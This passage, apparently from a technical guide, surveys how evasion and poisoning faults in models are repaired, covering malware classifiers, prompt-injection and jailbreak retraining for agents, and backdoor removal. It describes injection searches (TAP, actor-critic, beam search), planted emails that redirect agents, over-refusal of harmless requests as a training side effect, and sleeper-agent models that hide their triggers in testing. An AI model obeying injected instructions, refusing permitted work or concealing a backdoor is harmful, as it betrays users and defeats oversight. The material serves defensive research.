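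Other defences for malware classifiers look worse. Hiding a random quarter of each program's executable bytes from the classifier reduced the success of displacement attacks only from 86% to 65%. It also cut the share of ordinary malware detected from 96% to 56%, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 harmless programs. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences borrowed from image recognition against twelve attacks and found that only adversarial training was effective.

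The attacks that Lucas and colleagues used work only on 32-bit Windows programs that have not been packed. Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its code is hidden until it runs. Of the 278,316 programs in their collection, 126,009 (45%) were suitable. The researchers expect a real product to combine such a classifier with an unpacker and other defences, so a file would have to get past all of them.

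### Attacks of another kind or strength

The protection can end abruptly at the limit chosen in training. The MNIST network trained with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) performed well up to that limit, but its accuracy fell sharply soon after. An attacker who knows or guesses the limit only has to exceed it, if larger changes don't spoil the attack. An attacker who pads a program, for example, can easily add 200 kilobytes instead of 100.

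Training on one kind of attack gives some protection against others. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network also resisted attacks that limit the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. In the malware study, training on one attack reduced the success of attacks the network hadn't trained on by up to 65%. Lucas and colleagues also trained on a generic attack that inserts the most evasive bytes wherever they have the greatest effect, even if this breaks the program. The resulting classifier had some resistance to all three realistic attacks.

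Training on all three attacks together worked best. The resulting classifier resisted each attack almost as well as a classifier trained on that attack alone, so the malware company has good reason to include every evasion method it knows of, not only the one in the latest incident. This result doesn't show that the classifier would resist a fourth, unknown method.

Adaptive attacks have defeated most other defences against evasion. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that broke 13 published defences with attacks designed for each, and another that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Many of the failed defences hid the gradient without removing the weakness, and attackers found ways to approximate the gradient. An adversarially trained model has no such component to get around. Even an attacker who knows all about the training can only search harder for a damaging change,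 which brings gradual gains. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

A developer who wants a guarantee can use randomised smoothing. The model classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, it provably stays the same for every change to the input below a certain total size. The guarantee holds only for some inputs and small changes, and the noise reduces accuracy. Smoothing would not have helped the phishing detector, because cropping an image is a large change by this measure.

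### When the model's weights have leaked

Evasion is much easier for an attacker who has stolen the model. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, study what the owner can do after such a theft. Training a replacement on the same data helps little. In their tests on four image tasks, attacks made with the stolen model fooled that model 97.2% of the time on average, and still fooled a newly trained version 86.6% of the time.

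The Neo system makes the replacement model differ from the leaked one in a way it can detect. For each class, the owner adds unrelated artificial images to the training data under that class's label. Every version gets different ones, so the versions classify ordinary inputs alike but differ slightly on other inputs. The owner keeps the training data and the artificial images offline, where a second break-in to the server won't reach them.

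The new version then works alongside a filter. An attacker who has only the leaked model will fit the adversarial example closely to that model, so the loss for the attacker's label will be very low there and somewhat higher on the new version. Neo runs each input through the new version $F_{i+1}$, notes the label $y_t$ it assigns, and calculates

$$\Delta_{\max}(x) = \max_{j=1,\dots,i} \Big[\ell\big(F_{i+1}(x), y_t\big) - \ell\big(F_j(x), y_t\big)\Big]$$

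where $F_1$ to $F_i$ are the versions that have leaked. For ordinary inputs the difference is close to zero. Neo blocks the input if the difference exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets by deciding how many ordinary inputs the filter may block by mistake.

After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks while blocking 5% of ordinary inputs, and at least 98.9% while blocking 1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. An attacker who steals several versions can craft examples that fool all of them, but these examples fit each version less closely. A recovery counts as successful if at most 20% of attacks get through. By that standard, and with 5% of ordinary inputs blocked, Neo withstood an average of 7 to 11 successive leaks, depending on the task and attack. Existing methods for training models with different weaknesses withstood fewer than two.

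Stronger attacks were easier to catch because they fit the stolen model more closely, so Shan and colleagues also tried attackers who deliberately stopped short of the best adversarial example. In the most sophisticated version, few examples fooled the new model, and 37% of those also passed the filter. Attackers who used the stolen model to build their own imitation versions did more damage, lowering the number of recoverable leaks by up to 1.7.

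The false alarms would be a serious problem for the malware company. Malware researchers commonly judge detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while Neo's main results allow 5%. If the company's customers scan a million harmless files a day, even a 1% rate would block 10,000 of them. The filter also slows the service because every input has to run through all the leaked versions. After seven leaks, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 35 milliseconds instead of 5. The defender also has to know that a leak occurred, and Neo doesn't help against attacks made without the stolen model.

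Adversarial training may also help here. In the CIFAR-10 table above, attacks made against an ordinarily trained copy barely affected the robust network, which still classified 86.0% of images correctly. If the leaked model was trained ordinarily and its replacement is adversarially trained, most of the attacker's existing examples may stop working. The benefit would shrink if the replacement also leaked, since attacks made against one robust copy cut another's accuracy to 64.2%. The two teams tested different attacks, so this combination needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

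### New tricks and later updates

There is much less evidence on how long robustness lasts once a model is in use. One reason it may not last is that attackers change their methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. In a case US prosecutors described in 2022, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, and a model hardened against the 2020 methods would have had no particular protection against this.

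Ordinary inputs change too. Most of the web pages that the phishing detector had trouble classifying were new kinds of page, not disguised versions of old ones. A model can be robust around its training examples and still be wrong about unfamiliar inputs, whether or not an attacker made them.

The malware company updates its classifier to handle new inputs, and this can undo the repair. An ordinary update on new files has no inner maximisation, so nothing in it preserves the classifier's earlier resistance to evasion. To maintain that resistance, the company would have to generate adversarial examples in every scheduled training run, covering both old and new evasion methods. At one to ten days per epoch, a run of ten epochs would take between ten days and more than three months, and the classifier would not be trained on malware that appeared in the meantime. Faster training would therefore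 improve protection and save money.

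## Adversarial retraining of language models and agents

Evasion of a language model takes two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help that its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. Injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send messages, change files or spend money.

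Suppose the malware company has an agent that summarises customers' emails, and an attacker sends an email telling the agent to forward another customer's licence key. The agent receives the company's instructions and the email as one sequence of text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that current models don't perfectly separate instructions they should trust from data they shouldn't.

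Adversarial training has the same min-max objective for language models as for classifiers, but it is harder to carry out. The attacker can write any text, so there is no equivalent of limiting changes to an image to 8 brightness levels per pixel. The correct output is also a whole response instead of a label, and somebody has to produce it.

### The repair loop

After an incident, the developer works through these steps.

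1. Collect the attacks that worked, from logs and user reports, and generate more like them.
2. Run each one on the current model and keep those that succeed.
3. Write the correct response to each. For a jailbreak this is usually a refusal. For an injection, the agent should finish the user's task and ignore the hidden instruction. If it refused the whole task, anyone who could send it an email could stop it working.
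4. Train the model on these attacks and responses, together with ordinary conversations and harmless requests that resemble attacks.
5. Test the new model on attacks, tools and conversations kept out of training, and search for new attacks against it.
6. Release the model, watch for attacks that get through, and start again.

The search in step 5 is easy to skip because the developer already has a collection of attacks to test with. But those attacks succeeded against the old model, and their failure against the new one is little evidence of what an attacker could find next.

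### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini

Shi and colleagues followed this loop for Gemini 2.5, Google's model. In their tests, the attacker wanted the agent to send out private information from a conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so one text $t$ has to work across many user requests $u$ and private details $d$:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\; \mathbb{E}_{u,\,d}\Big[ s\big(M(u, d, t)\big) \Big]$$

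Here $M$ is the model, and $s$ is 1 if the model makes the tool call the attacker wants, with the right private data in it, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers automated the search for the text $t$ in three ways. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), another language model rewrites the text repeatedly and keeps the most promising versions. In the actor-critic attack, one model generates texts and another suggests improvements, guided by the target's probability of complying. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without injection defences, at least one method succeeded on over 70% of test conversations in every scenario. Producing a highly successful text cost the attacker less than $10.

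To build the training set, the researchers generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data. They then inserted successful attacks, using the texts from the three searches as models for thousands more. To get correct responses, they warned the model in the prompt not to reveal private information, and kept the responses that completed the user's task and ignored the attack. Because these responses came from the model itself, training on them was less likely to disturb its other behaviour. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and doesn't need a written answer for each attack.

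The table shows attack success rates on the two models, with a new search for attacks against each. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

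Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the drop in percentage points from an average of 89% to 42%. But an attacker would use the best method rather than an average one, and the calendar tool was almost as vulnerable to TAP as before. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model in other ways.

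When the researchers reused 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at this test.

In the calendar scenario, adding the warning to the prompt worked better than the training. TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8% with the warning alone and 6.2% with both the warning and the training. But the warning can interfere when a user does want to share private data. The researchers also suspect that it suits their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and may work less well against longer attacks. Google DeepMind measured all these figures itself, on the model without the public product's other safeguards.

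### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on websites for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent, rewarding successful injections. The attacking model can test an attack in a simulator before settling on it, and the simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outside users, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

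The attacking model could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent on the newly found attacks, prioritizing those that still worked against it, and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also used the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt.

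This is closer to the min-max objective than training on a fixed collection, because the attacker keeps searching against updated versions of the agent. However, OpenAI's account includes no attack success rates for the agent before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

OpenAI did publish figures for a later system, GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play against defending models and used to improve GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, one type of attack succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. These figures also come from OpenAI's own tests.

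### Training against changes inside the model

Searching for attack texts takes a lot of computation because text is discrete. A developer can't follow the gradient by changing a word slightly, as they can by changing a pixel's brightness. One well-known method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of only 20 tokens.

Latent adversarial training avoids this search by altering the model's internal activations instead of its input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts: $f_\theta$ turns the prompt $x_i$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ turns those into a response. If $y_i$ is the desired response, the objective can be written as

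$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The change $\delta_i$ can point in any direction, but its total size must not exceed $\varepsilon$. Activations are continuous, so the developer can find a damaging change with projected gradient descent, as with images.

In the targeted version, each harmful prompt comes with a harmless and a harmful response. The inner step searches for a change to the activations that makes the harmful response more likely, and the outer step trains the model to give the harmless one anyway. A separate set of ordinary conversations helps preserve the model's normal behaviour.

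Unlike training on attack texts, which teaches the model about particular wordings, latent training needs no attack texts, so it is useful when the developer has captured only a few attacks or expects new ones. However, a change inside the model may not correspond to any text a person could write, so some of the training may go into resisting impossible attacks. A real attack might also move the activations further than $\varepsilon$. Shi and colleagues cite work on a related method that alters the numbers representing each token at the model's input. In that work, the resulting robustness carried over to some attacks written as text.

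### Updating a separate filter

A developer can also update a filter that checks each prompt before the model answers it, without retraining the model itself. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the developer has observed only a few jailbreaks. It assumed that the developer can recognise harmful answers in a later review, even if that review is too slow to stop them.

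They tested six jailbreak strategies against three models, including GPT-4o, protected by a filter based on a language model with 8 billion weights. For each strategy, they took one successful example and had another language model write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the filter on the example, the imitations and harmless prompts.

This cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and by more than 15 on variants new to the filter, such as the same strategy with a different code for disguising the request. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Filters made of text-matching rules also did well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on the variants.

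Updating a filter is faster than retraining a large model and easier to reverse, and it can't damage the model's other abilities. It suits attacks that each do limited harm, because the developer can respond only after someone notices an attack. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage. They didn't test attacks designed around the filter's update process.

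A filter can also miss a prompt injection, because an injected instruction can look like an ordinary note about company procedure, and only comparing it with the user's request reveals that it doesn't belong. If the filter does catch the instruction, it usually blocks the whole email or page, whereas a well-trained agent could still summarise the rest.

OpenAI now uses both approaches. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect attempts at cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it put more work into training the model itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

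### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

Adaptive attacks have beaten defences for language models, much as they beat defences for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

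Three of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on training the model. A fixed set of prompt injections succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, and an automated search raised this to 96%. An attacking model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time against both StruQ and the jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues argue that here too, training on a fixed set of attacks isn't enough, and the training has to search for new ones as it goes.

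Separate filters did little better. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. The filters stayed fixed during the attack, so the result doesn't show how well a filter would work if its owner kept updating it, as Peng and colleagues propose. The twelve defences also didn't include latent adversarial training.

People still outperformed the automated search. On a selected set of cases, more than 500 participants in an online competition collectively found a successful attack for every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

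These tests were demanding because the researchers used large amounts of computing power and, when attacking filters, gave their search each filter's confidence score. A criminal attacking a commercial service would usually get less feedback and might be blocked after many failed attempts. The researchers also used different test sets for different defences, so readers can't use the percentages to rank the defences. Even so, a developer who has trained a model on past attacks should expect a determined attacker to find new ones.

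### Attack success rates in the 2026 system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which report safety tests of a new model. Some now give attack success rates for repeated attempts, which are more informative than a single figure. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some attacks evidently keep failing however often the attacker repeats them. Even so, a model that looks safe after one attempt can be quite vulnerable after a hundred.

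The setting matters just as much. According to figures VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

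Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has much lower rates. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts on a prompt injection test from the security firm Gray Swan, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
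| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. An outside firm supplied the test, but Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the result. The figures also shouldn't be compared directly with the older ones for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, since the attacks and settings may differ.

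The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from another result in the card, in which no attack on the browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Real attackers also don't choose scenarios at random, and will look for ones that the test left out.

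OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists both jailbreaks and prompt injections significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its *Safety overview* (2026) gives no rates for either. Like the Anthropic figures, the claim is about a whole new model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from adversarial training.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so an attack success rate means little without also measuring how the model responds to harmless requests. Training on many refusals can make a model refuse harmless questions that resemble attacks. For example, the malware company's analysts need an assistant that will discuss how a piece of ransomware works.

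Claude Sonnet 5 shows this side effect. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI says that Astra avoided this trade-off, handling unsafe requests better and refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. This spares other users some refusals but depends on flagging the right people.

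Filters can also block harmless inputs. All five rapid response methods that Peng and colleagues tested raised the refusal rate on ordinary ChatGPT queries, though the fine-tuned filter raised it only slightly. That may be partly because the harmless prompts used to train that filter came from the same collection as the test queries. Nasr and colleagues found that filters couldn't catch the more innocent-looking injections without blocking many more harmless inputs.

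For an agent, the equivalent mistake is to ignore instructions that the user wants it to follow, such as the tasks in a colleague's email that a manager has asked it to carry out. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5, and a version of it scored on a par with other leading models in a public ranking based on users' preferences. This is good evidence that the training didn't make the model generally worse, but such a ranking would be unlikely to reveal whether an agent had started to ignore legitimate instructions in emails.

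### How long the protection lasts

Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke representation rerouting, the defence technique behind Circuit Breakers, within hours of its release. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so it plans to repeat its loop indefinitely.

Developers have reason to repeat adversarial retraining when they replace a model, as well as in response to attackers. They replace models often, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. Shi and colleagues tested successive versions of Gemini from early 2024 and found no improvement in robustness to match the gains in ability. Some versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

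Gains on familiar attacks may not carry over to other tests. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and its own tests showed a large improvement on one of those attacks, but on the Gray Swan test GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5. Progress can also be uneven within one update. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but became slightly easier to manipulate through harmful system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) and through prefilling, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

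Developers can guard against such setbacks by saving old attacks and testing every new version against them, as OpenAI did with Astra for jailbreaks found in earlier testing. If the malware company rents its agent's model from a supplier, it should keep its own collection too, because the supplier may replace the model without knowing which attacks the company has already suffered.

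## Choosing between the two remedies, and combining them

Cleansing the data does nothing against evasion, because an attacker can evade even a model trained on clean data. Adversarial retraining has had mixed results against poisoning. In some experiments it undid nearly all the damage, but in others it made a backdoor work better.

Most of these experiments trained a model from scratch on poisoned data. A company in a hurry would be more likely to continue training the compromised model, and the evidence on that approach comes mainly from language models.

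### Small changes to many training examples

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies "delusive" attacks, a clean-label form of availability poisoning. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled training examples so that the model fails on ordinary inputs. The attacker may alter every example, in which case cleansing would leave no data to train on.

Their argument for adversarial training is short. Let $x$ be an original example and $\hat x$ the attacker's version, at most $\varepsilon$ away. Then $x$ is itself one of the inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat x$, so

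$$\ell\big(f(x),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert x'-\hat x\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x'),\, y\big)$$

Adversarial training on the poisoned set minimises the right-hand side, averaged over the data. If the developer can make this average small, the loss on the clean originals must be small too, even though the developer never sees them.

A simplified model that Tao and colleagues analyse shows how this works. In it, one strong feature averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, 10,000 weak features average 0.01 and −0.01, and every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier for clean data uses all the features and is right 92% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.02 in the training data reverses the sign of its average. A classifier fitted to that data gives the weak features the wrong sign, so on clean inputs they cancel the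 strong one on average and accuracy drops to 50%. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.02 produces a classifier that ignores any feature whose average a change of that size could reverse. This classifier relies on the strong feature alone and is right 84% of the time.

The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

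| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Each altered to resemble another class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| One misleading pattern added per class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| One random pattern added per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

The random patterns took six seconds to generate and still reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to chance. Adversarial training restored accuracy to almost the level it would have reached on clean data, but that level is nine points below what ordinary training reaches on clean data. Training on random noise instead of the worst-case change barely helped.

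The developer has to guess the attacker's limit. In further tests, setting the training limit too low left much of the damage in place, while setting it too high slightly lowered accuracy. Adding clean images to the training set helped.

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes a later attack, EntF, that gets around the defence by altering training examples so that different classes share features. EntF challenges the earlier consensus that poison does little harm if the limit used in training is at least as large as the attacker's. The inequality above still holds, but it gives only a weak guarantee if the attacker has made the right-hand side hard to reduce.

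### Training against simulated poison

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training to defend against poisoning. For each batch of training images, the method simulates an attacker who poisons the training data, rather than one who alters inputs once the model is in use.

1. Put most of the images in a "poison" group and the rest in a "target" group.
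2. Choose a false label for the targets, the one that is most common in the poison group.
3. Alter the poison group slightly, so that training on it would push the model towards giving the targets that false label.
4. Train the model on both groups with their original labels.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with attackers who knew about the defence. Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack on one chosen image, succeeded in 18 of 20 trials against an undefended network and in none against a defended one.

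Filtering did better in an easier case, where the developer retrained only the last layer of a network and the poisoned images clustered around the target. Filtering with spectral signatures stopped the attack in all 20 trials, kept accuracy at 92% and took nine minutes. Training on simulated poison took 40 minutes, failed to stop the attack twice and lowered accuracy to 89%. Ordinary adversarial training failed only once but lowered accuracy to 78%. However, the researchers gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know.

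Two filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, failed against a backdoor whose trigger was a small patch on 5% of the images. They left attack success at 69% or more and lowered accuracy by at least ten points. A very simple version of simulated poisoning, which pastes a patch from one training image onto another, cut attack success from 70% to 26% for a checkerboard trigger and from 80% to 26% for a browser logo. Accuracy fell by about half a point at most, and training took no longer. A backdoor that works a quarter of the time is still a serious fault, but the precaution has so little downside that it is reasonable to add it to any retraining on cleansed images.

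### How adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite effect. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class, and left the labels unchanged. The table shows how often the sticker then worked on test images.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
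|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

With less poison, the gap widened on CIFAR-10 but narrowed on the other two collections. When the researchers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, the sticker worked 15% of the time after ordinary training and 89% after adversarial training. When they poisoned the same share of ImageNet, the rates were 0.6% and 21%.

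Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks rely on. They mapped which pixels most affected each prediction and found that the adversarially trained network used larger, more recognisable features. A sticker that always appears with the same label is such a feature. The explanation is incomplete, because adversarial training also made a much subtler trigger, which removed the blue from a few pixels, more effective. The NeurIPS meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) suggests a narrower claim, that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the label.

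*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) similarly summarises later studies as showing that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may make a model easier to backdoor. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed that the effect depends heavily on the type of attack. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on poisoned images, varying the kind of change the attack could make to each image.

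| Trigger | Change allowed in training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Small patch | Brightness, up to 12 levels | about 80% | 100% |
| Small patch | Brightness, up to 16 levels | about 70% | near 0% |
| Small patch | Pixels shifted slightly | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Cartoon blended into the image | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Cartoon blended into the image | Brightness, up to 4 levels | 87.2% | 4.6% |

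Shifting the pixels distorts a patch trigger, so the network can't rely on it, but the blended cartoon trigger still worked about 80% of the time after the same training. A defender who doesn't know the trigger so needs both kinds of change. Gao and colleagues combined them and cut average attack success over seven backdoors from 97% to 2%. Clean accuracy fell by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, far more than a developer would lose by deleting a few hundred suspect images.

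The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, which failed, but this was a weak test. The attack worked at most 49% of the time even against ordinary training, and they ran it only against training on brightness changes, not against the combination.

### Why the results differ

Whether the training covers the kind of change the attacker made explains most of the results. Tao's attackers made small changes to pixels, which the network had been trained to ignore. A patch changes a few pixels a lot, so this training doesn't cover it. Training on small brightness changes makes matters worse, because it discourages the network from using faint features and leaves the patch as one of the few reliable clues. Shifting pixels or pasting in patches during training makes the patch an unreliable clue.

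This rule has exceptions in both directions. The trigger for the WaNet backdoor is a slight warping of the whole image, which can probably change individual pixels by more than the limit allows, yet Gao and colleagues weakened WaNet with every kind of adversarial training they tried. EntF's changes, by contrast, can stay within the limit and still do harm.

The rule suggests a risk for the malware company, because its 500 poisoned files have correct labels and share a conspicuous combination of properties, much like Weng's stickers. Training the classifier to withstand padding would leave that combination just as reliable a sign of a harmless file, and might make the classifier depend on it more. These experiments all used images, so the company would have to test this on its own files.

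### Language models that are already poisoned

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), gave language models backdoors, including one that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated the year was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training taught some of these models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in testing but kept the backdoor. This fits the rule above, because if the adversarial prompts don't contain the trigger, the model can meet the training objective by misbehaving only when the real trigger is present.

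Latent adversarial training can avoid this problem because it alters the model's activations instead of the prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* reports that the method removed backdoors more effectively than preference training alone, when the trigger was unknown and the harmful response was only vaguely described. The researchers' evidence comes from other backdoors, so it does not establish their suggestion that the method solves the sleeper agent problem.

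Another approach is to find the trigger before retraining. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that generate text by filling in masked words. A detection method called UNMASK identifies the trigger, and the developer uses that trigger to retrain a small set of added weights on 512 ordinary prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no change in the quality of ordinary answers.

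A developer can also try to displace an unknown backdoor with a harmless one. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained a second backdoor with a known trigger into poisoned agents, then made the agents unlearn it. Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. *Backdoor in the Loop* tried a similar method on a retriever, but the original backdoor survived, so the method needs to be tested on each new kind of model.

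Removing a known trigger can leave similar triggers working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that unlearning reduced the original trigger's success in image classifiers nearly to chance, but that altered triggers remained highly effective. The altered triggers worked best when the attacker could make large changes to each pixel, so some of their success may be evasion. If so, adversarial retraining is the right remedy for that part.

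### Matching the remedy to the fault

The table assumes that the operator has already contained the incident and diagnosed the fault.

| Fault | What the operator knows about the poison | Time and budget | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | There is none | Enough for a long training run | Adversarial retraining on the existing data |
| Evasion | There is none | Service has to resume today | Filter or review inputs that use the known trick, and retrain later |
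| Poisoning | Nearly all of it, or the date it began | Enough to retrain | Cleanse the data and retrain from scratch |
| Poisoning | The trigger, but few of the examples | Enough to retrain | Retrain on the remaining data plus examples that carry the trigger and correct labels |
| Poisoning | The trigger | Too little to retrain | Fine-tune on examples that carry the trigger and correct labels, or try dampening |
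| Poisoning | Small changes to most of the data | Enough for a long training run | Replace the data, or use adversarial training from fresh weights |
| Poisoning | Neither the examples nor the trigger | Any | Roll back to a version from before the poisoning, or use a model trained on other data |
| Both | Most of the examples, or the trigger | Enough for a long training run | Cleanse first, then use adversarial training from fresh weights |

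The fourth row is the least certain. Correctly labeled examples contradict the attacker's rule, but clean-label poison left in the data still supports it, so the operator may have to search again.

### When both attacks occurred

Suppose the malware company finds the 500 poisoned files and also learns that attackers are padding their malware. It should proceed in this order.

1. Search for the poison with the compromised classifier or an ordinarily trained copy. Weng and colleagues found that the precision of spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 50% when they moved from an ordinarily trained network to an adversarially trained one. They also switched from falsely labelled poison to clean-label poison, which may account for some of the drop.
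2. Remove the suspect files and close the route they took. Recall matters even more than usual here, because adversarial training can strengthen leftover poison that would have had little effect after ordinary training.
3. If adversarial training will take weeks, retrain ordinarily on the cleansed data and use that classifier in the meantime, with extra checks for padded files.
4. Train the final classifier adversarially from fresh weights on the cleansed data.
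5. Test the final classifier for the backdoor again, even if the temporary one passed.

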